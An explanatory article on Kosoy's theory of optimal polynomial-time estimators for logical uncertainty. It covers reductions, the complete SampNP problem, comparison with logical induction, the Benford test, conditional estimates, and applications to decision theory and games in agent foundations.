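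Each size has, in effect, only one question, and for any single question, some trivial program gives the right answer. Answering ½ is therefore not optimal, though it might seem reasonable for someone who can't tell whether a program halts. MIRI similarly explains that an optimal estimator may not exist because there can be several incomparable estimators, with no single estimator that improves on all of them.

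The halting example is consistent with both existence theorems. Logarithmic advice can include the missing bit, and a uniform sampler for the problem would have to solve the halting problem.

### Why ordinary reductions fail

Complexity theorists compare problems using reductions, which are efficient algorithms that turn each question of one problem into a question of another with the same answer. Anyone who can solve the second problem can therefore also solve the first. But Kosoy uses hidden bits to show that an optimal estimator for the second problem does not necessarily provide one for the first.

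Let the second problem be the hidden-bit problem, which presents g(s) and r. The first problem asks for the same bit but presents s and r, which makes the bit trivial to compute. Applying g to s turns an instance of the first problem into an instance of the second with the same answer and the right distribution. An estimate of ½ is optimal for the second problem, at least when the estimator's time is polynomial in the length of s. The same estimate scores ¼ on the first problem, where computing the bit directly would score 0, because the reduction replaces s with g(s) and so discards the information that made the first problem easy.

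Kosoy therefore requires reductions to be *pseudo-invertible*. Given a question y of the second problem, an efficient sampler must generate a random question x that reduces to y, with approximately the right distribution. In the example, the sampler would have to recover s from g(s), which no efficient algorithm can do.

With such a sampler, optimality carries over from the second problem to the first. Let P be optimal for the second problem, and suppose another estimator Q did better on the first problem than P does through the reduction. Then we could estimate the answer to any question y of the second problem by generating a matching x and reporting Q's estimate for x. Since x and y have the same answer, this would do better than P on the second problem, contradicting P's optimality.

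### The complete problem for SampNP

A problem in SampNP pairs an NP question, which asks whether any string passes a certain quick check, with a distribution of instances that an efficient algorithm can sample. Kosoy adapts a standard construction to define a SampNP problem to which every other one reduces pseudo-invertibly. Under suitable resource limits, an optimal estimator for this *complete* problem would yield one for every problem in SampNP.

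Each question in the complete problem contains a random checking program, a time limit, a random sampling program and the string x that the sampling program produces. The answer is yes if there is a string y for which the checking program accepts x and y within the time limit. To reduce another SampNP problem to this one, we insert that problem's checking and sampling programs. The reduction is easy to invert because x appears in the question unchanged.

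If the inserted checker and sampler total m bits, a random program begins with them with probability 2^(−m). That probability doesn't depend on the size of the question, so the reduction works asymptotically, but the allowed error becomes 2^m times larger. If the two programs total 1,000 bits, the bound is useless until the original error falls to around 2^(−1000).

The complete problem has an optimal estimator with logarithmic advice, by the first existence theorem. It probably has none without advice, because if it had one, a randomized algorithm could decide in quasi-polynomial time every NP problem that has one question per input size. Kosoy leaves the case of constant advice open. Her existence proof needs more than constant advice, and her argument against estimators without advice doesn't carry over, since one bit of advice can supply the answer when there is only one question per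 size.

Kosoy relates this case to Impagliazzo's five "worlds", which are possibilities for how hard NP problems are. In Heuristica, NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average, so an efficient algorithm solves the complete problem on average and is automatically optimal. If no such algorithm exists, an optimal estimator with constant advice may or may not exist, which could divide the remaining worlds further. The constant advice makes the match with Impagliazzo's list imperfect, and Kosoy suspects that the question has a natural version without it.

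## Comparison with logical induction and use in agent foundations

Kosoy's paper appeared in the same year as *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a rival account of logical uncertainty also from MIRI. *Logical Induction* treats probabilities as prices in a market that runs indefinitely. The prices count as reasonable if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from them at limited risk.

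### The logical induction criterion

A share in a sentence is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 75%. On each day n, the market sets a price for every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A *deductive process* publishes theorems, and D_n is the finite set it has published by day n. A trader has time polynomial in n to compute how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell that day. These amounts can depend on the prices so far, but only continuously, so they can't jump when a price changes slightly.

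Some shares never pay out, because some sentences are never proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings in every "world" that is still possible. These worlds are the assignments of truth values that agree with D_n and obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader *exploits* the market if her net worth is bounded below but not above, over all days and all worlds still possible on those days. A market is a **logical inductor** if no efficient trader exploits it.

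Suppose a sentence and its negation both cost 60 cents. A trader who sells one share of each receives $1.20 and owes one dollar, whichever is true. If the market kept offering those prices, she could make 20 cents a day forever without risk. The two prices in a logical inductor must therefore approach a total of one dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process, and they derive calibration and many other properties from the logical induction criterion alone.

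### Where the two theories differ

A logical inductor gives a probability to every sentence, including the ones Kosoy considered doubtful. If the deductive process lists the theorems of standard set theory, and that theory is consistent, the price of the continuum hypothesis converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. Her objection still applies in part, because a share in the continuum hypothesis never pays out. Its price only has to be consistent with the prices of related sentences and not converge to 0 or 1 without proof.

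Logical inductors also don't require a distribution over questions. Suppose the nth sentence is "the digit of π at position 2^n is a 7", and these digits are too hard for efficient traders to predict. The price of the nth sentence on day n then approaches 10 cents, a probability of 10%. If we made that sentence the only question of size n, an optimal estimator wouldn't give 10%, because a single bit of advice would contain the answer, as in the halting example. To get 10%, we have to draw the position at random from a large range, so that short advice can't cover all the answers.

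Kosoy's adversary bets on a batch of questions from a fixed distribution, and optimality requires its average winnings on that batch to be small. In logical induction, the adversary is a trader that acts over time, sees which of its earlier bets the deductive process has settled, and can reinvest its profits. Both criteria are purely asymptotic, however, so changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor.

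The main advantage of Kosoy's approach is speed. An optimal estimator runs in polynomial time, whereas Garrabrant and colleagues place that limit on the traders and concede that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently. A better algorithm could not remove this difference entirely, because of sentences such as "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". If the market computed its prices in polynomial time, a trader could compute them too, and decide in advance to buy such a sentence when its price is below 50 cents and sell it otherwise. The trader would gain at least 50 cents each time the deductive process settled one of these sentences, and would exploit the market by waiting for each bet to settle before making the next. So if the deductive process eventually settles all such sentences, no logical inductor can run in polynomial time.

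A logical inductor is an ordinary program with no advice string, whereas Kosoy's general constructions need one unless the problem is samplable.

Logical inductors are also better at keeping related beliefs consistent. In the limit, they assign probability 1 to every theorem and never make a sentence more probable than its consequences. Long before that, their probabilities come to fit patterns that an efficient trader could exploit, such as the fact that a program's output can't be both 0 and 1. Kosoy's optimal estimates for different properties of the same questions also add up approximately, but only on average over the chosen distribution, and the theory has no single set of beliefs that covers all of mathematics.

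These differences make it hard to derive one criterion from the other. A logical inductor's prices take too long to compute to serve as an optimal estimator, and an optimal estimator covers only one family of questions. Kosoy's paper doesn't cite *Logical Induction*, even in the 2019 revision, and Garrabrant and colleagues don't mention her paper in their survey of related work.

### The Benford test

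Kosoy proved a result about a benchmark from Scott Garrabrant's earlier work. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* introduces the Benford test, which uses sentences of the form "the first digit of this number is 1", where the number depends on n and is far too large to compute. If n is a power of 10, the sentence is always true. For other n, Benford's law suggests that it is true about 30.1% of the time (log₁₀ 2), with no efficient way to predict when. An algorithm passes the test if its probabilities approach 1 for powers of 10 and log₁₀ 2 for other n. A programmer could write those values into the algorithm, so passing is impressive only for a general method.

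*Optimal predictor schemes pass a Benford test* adapts Garrabrant's idea of an irreducible pattern, a set of answers that looks to efficient algorithms like tosses of a biased coin. Fix a time bound t and an average α. For every polynomial p there must be a constant c such that, whenever a program W running within time p(t) selects m ≥ 3 strings of length at most k, the average answer on those strings is within

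c · |W| · √(log log m / m)

of α, where |W| is the length of the program. Kosoy's version allows W to toss coins (m is then an expected number), permits any polynomial in t as a time limit, and applies to any function with values between 0 and 1. Garrabrant's original was about which sentences are provable.

Her theorem has these conditions:

- The questions are uniformly random strings of k bits.
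- The time bound is t(k) = 2^((log k)^φ(k)), rounded down, where φ(k) grows without limit but slowly enough that (log k)^(2φ(k)+1)/2^k tends to 0.
- The true answers form an irreducible pattern with average α for this t.
- The estimator is optimal among algorithms with polynomially many coin tosses and logarithmic advice, where "small error" means an error whose average over computing times, on the log log scale, tends to 0.

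The estimates then approach α in the sense that their mean squared distance from α, averaged over computing times up to t(k) on the log log scale, tends to 0 as k grows.

The constant estimate α is optimal exactly when no efficient yes-or-no test correlates with f − α, which is the orthogonality condition for a constant. Since optimal estimators mostly agree with each other, any other optimal estimator must also stay close to α. The time bound has to exceed every quasi-polynomial because an optimal estimator in this setting eventually gives accurate estimates of anything computable in quasi-polynomial time. The bound also can't be too large, because longer computing times come with longer advice, and the permitted deviation grows with the length of the program.

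This is weaker than the original test. To apply the theorem, we have to leave out the powers of 10, because a program could select only those, and the answer is yes for all of them. If we put them back, an optimal estimator could still assign 30.1% to every power of 10, since they make up a vanishing share of k-bit numbers. If the deductive process eventually proves the sentences about powers of 10, a logical inductor has to do better, because a trader could otherwise keep buying those sentences while they were underpriced.

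### Estimates under false conditions

Agent foundations is the search for mathematical models of rational agents. Researchers in the field study logical uncertainty partly because an agent choosing an action has to consider what would follow from the actions it won't take. Suppose a deterministic program has to take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its code makes it take the $10. In classical logic, the statement "if it takes the $5, it gets a million dollars" is then true, because a false premise implies everything.

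People handle such questions better than this. A mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false might answer that some elliptic curves would not be modular. Garrabrant and colleagues say a good reasoner should give sensible answers to such questions, but they consider it unclear how well their own algorithm does.

Kosoy proposes using conditional estimates. An optimal estimator for f given a condition only has to perform well on questions where the condition holds, but it is an algorithm, so it can be run on the others too. That requirement alone doesn't prevent two optimal estimators from giving completely different answers on those other questions. But she proves that they mostly agree there as well, provided that an efficient reasoner can't tell when the condition fails.

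Suppose the condition holds with probability q, and let R be an estimator for it that meets the orthogonality condition and never outputs less than some r > 0. Let P and Q be two conditional estimators for f, and let δ be their mean squared difference on questions where the condition holds, which is small by the uniqueness theorem. Then, over all questions,

E[(P − Q)²] ≤ (qδ + δ′)/r

for some δ′ in the fall space.

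To prove this, let A be 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An efficient test can compute (P − Q)², so R's errors barely correlate with it, and E[R·(P − Q)²] differs from E[A·(P − Q)²], which equals qδ, by at most δ′. Since R never falls below r, E[R·(P − Q)²] is at least r·E[(P − Q)²]. Therefore r·E[(P − Q)²] ≤ qδ + δ′, and dividing by r gives the bound.

If the condition has probability ½ and R never falls below ¼, the bound is four times qδ + δ′. So an error of 0.001 becomes at most 0.004, even though half the questions now violate the condition.

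Kosoy gives a simple case where these values are also the ones we would expect. Suppose an efficient algorithm computes f correctly whenever the condition holds. If the condition is unpredictable enough, the conditional estimate will be close to that algorithm's output even where the condition is false. An agent that can easily work out the payoff of an action it takes would therefore assign nearly the same payoff to that action when it doesn't take it.

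The guarantee no longer holds if an efficient algorithm can recognise the questions where the condition is false. R can then be close to zero on those questions, and P and Q can output anything there without worsening their conditional scores. An agent that can predict its own choices has this problem. It could let an unpredictable bit decide some of its choices, but the guarantee is weak for actions it rarely tries this way. If it tries an action on an unpredictable 1% of occasions, r is at most about 0.01 and the bound is at least 100 times qδ + δ′.

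Even a stable estimate can lead an agent to choose badly. Suppose an agent tries to cross a bridge only when a hidden bit is 1, and the bridge's owner closes the bridge exactly when that bit is 1. The estimated chance of getting across, given that the agent tries, is 0. By the theorem, this estimate is also stable when the bit is 0, but the bridge is open then and the agent would have got across if it had tried.

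*Counterfactuals thick and thin* raises a related difficulty for logical induction. If we correctly guess that a coin will land heads, we can ask what would have happened if we had guessed tails. We could hold the coin's result fixed and conclude that we would have been wrong, or hold fixed that the guess matches the coin and conclude that the coin would have landed tails. The second answer is absurd, but a joint probability distribution over guesses and coin results doesn't rule it out. In everyday life we rule it out with a causal model, but neither logical induction nor Kosoy's theory provides one for mathematical facts.

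### Agents that choose at random

Conditional estimates need adjusting when an agent chooses at random, because its program then settles only the probability of each action. In January 2016, Kosoy proposed finding the value of each action by linear regression. If p_a is the probability that the agent takes action a, and u is its expected utility given its program and the environment, we choose values v_a that minimise

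E[(u − Σ p_a v_a)²].

Suppose two cases are equally likely. In one, the agent takes action A with probability 0.8 and has an expected utility of 8. In the other, it takes A with probability 0.4 and has an expected utility of 4. Regression gives A a value of 10 and the alternative, B, a value of 0, which fits both cases exactly. Weighting each case's utility by the probability of the action would instead give 6.7 for A and 5 for B, a difference of 1.7 rather than 10.

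When every p_a is 0 or 1, regression gives the ordinary conditional expectation. Regression gives no unique answer if the probabilities don't vary enough between cases, just as an ordinary conditional expectation is undefined when its condition has probability zero. Kosoy showed that optimal estimators can approximate the values regression gives too, and that the results are stable when there is enough variation. The aim was to formalise updateless decision theory, in which an agent evaluates what would follow logically from its program producing a given output.

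### Estimators that predict each other

Agents in a game also have to predict each other, so the true answer to one agent's question can depend on another agent's estimates, or on its own. Kosoy calls a collection of such problems a reflective system. She looks for a set of estimators in which each is optimal for the problem that the whole set creates.

The earlier existence theorem doesn't cover this, because changing an estimator's advice can change the answers it has to predict. Suppose the true answer is 1 if the estimator's expected output is below ½, and 0 otherwise. Once that estimator's advice is fixed, the answer is either 0 or 1, and a competing estimator with one bit of advice could output it exactly. The original estimator can't, since an output near 1 makes the answer 0 and an output near 0 makes it 1.

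Random advice solves the problem. If the advice makes the estimator output slightly less than ½ half the time and slightly more than ½ the other half, the true answer averaged over the advice is ½. The estimator is then almost exactly right. Garrabrant and colleagues face the same paradox with a sentence about its own price, and avoid it by requiring traders to respond continuously to prices.

Kosoy proves that every reflective system has a set of mutually optimal estimators with random advice. The proof resembles Nash's proof that games have equilibria:

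1. For each estimator and each setting of the size parameters, take all probability distributions over a finite list of programs that could serve as advice.
2. Any choice of these distributions determines the true answers, and so determines which programs have the lowest Brier scores.
3. Map the choice to the set of all distributions that use only those best programs. This set is never empty, and it contains every mixture of its members.
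4. The Kakutani–Glicksberg–Fan theorem, a general fixed-point theorem, then guarantees a choice that belongs to its own set of best responses.

As with a single estimator, averaging over computing times then shows that no efficient competitor does noticeably better. The proof gives no method for finding the advice. Kosoy left these results out of the 2016 paper.

### Games and successors

*Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems* applies these systems to causal decision theory (CDT), in which an agent judges an action by its effects. Each player estimates the payoff of each available action by predicting the output of a function that takes the action as input, computes what the other players do, and returns the resulting utility. The function is defined for every action, so no false premise arises. The player takes the action with the highest estimated payoff.

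Choosing the action with the highest estimated value normally favours actions whose value has been overestimated. An optimal estimator mostly avoids this because the rule for choosing an action is efficient. If the chosen actions were overestimated on average, an adversary could use the rule to find and exploit the error. For a finite set of actions, the player's average payoff therefore falls below that of any other efficient way of choosing by at most a small error.

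In a game, the result is a limited version of an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a vanishing amount by switching to a strategy with a somewhat smaller time allowance. Since optimality here holds on average over computing times, each player also picks its computing time at random.

Kosoy also considers players that choose each action with probability proportional to 2^(u/T), where u is the action's estimated utility and T is a "temperature". With T = 0.1, an action worth 0.6 is twice as likely as one worth 0.5. These players approximately maximise expected utility plus T times the entropy of their choice, a term that favours randomness. Their choice probabilities vary smoothly with the estimates, so ordinary advice is enough as long as all players have comparable time limits and T doesn't fall to zero too quickly.

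A commenter on the post thought the approach looked more promising than reflective oracles, an earlier device that lets idealised agents with unlimited computing power reason about each other. The commenter found the theorems hard to follow and asked what they implied for large games, where finding even an approximate equilibrium may be intractable. Kosoy replied that her result keeps the number of strategies fixed, and that the difficulty comes from computing the payoffs. The result therefore doesn't answer how very rational players should behave in games with many strategies.

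She also hoped to use these systems for Vingean reflection, the problem of how an agent can trust a successor whose reasoning it can't reproduce in detail. The agent and its possible successors would each have an estimator in the system, so the agent could estimate a successor's performance without running it. Garrabrant and colleagues have a more developed result on a related question. They prove that a logical inductor comes to trust its future probabilities more than its current ones.
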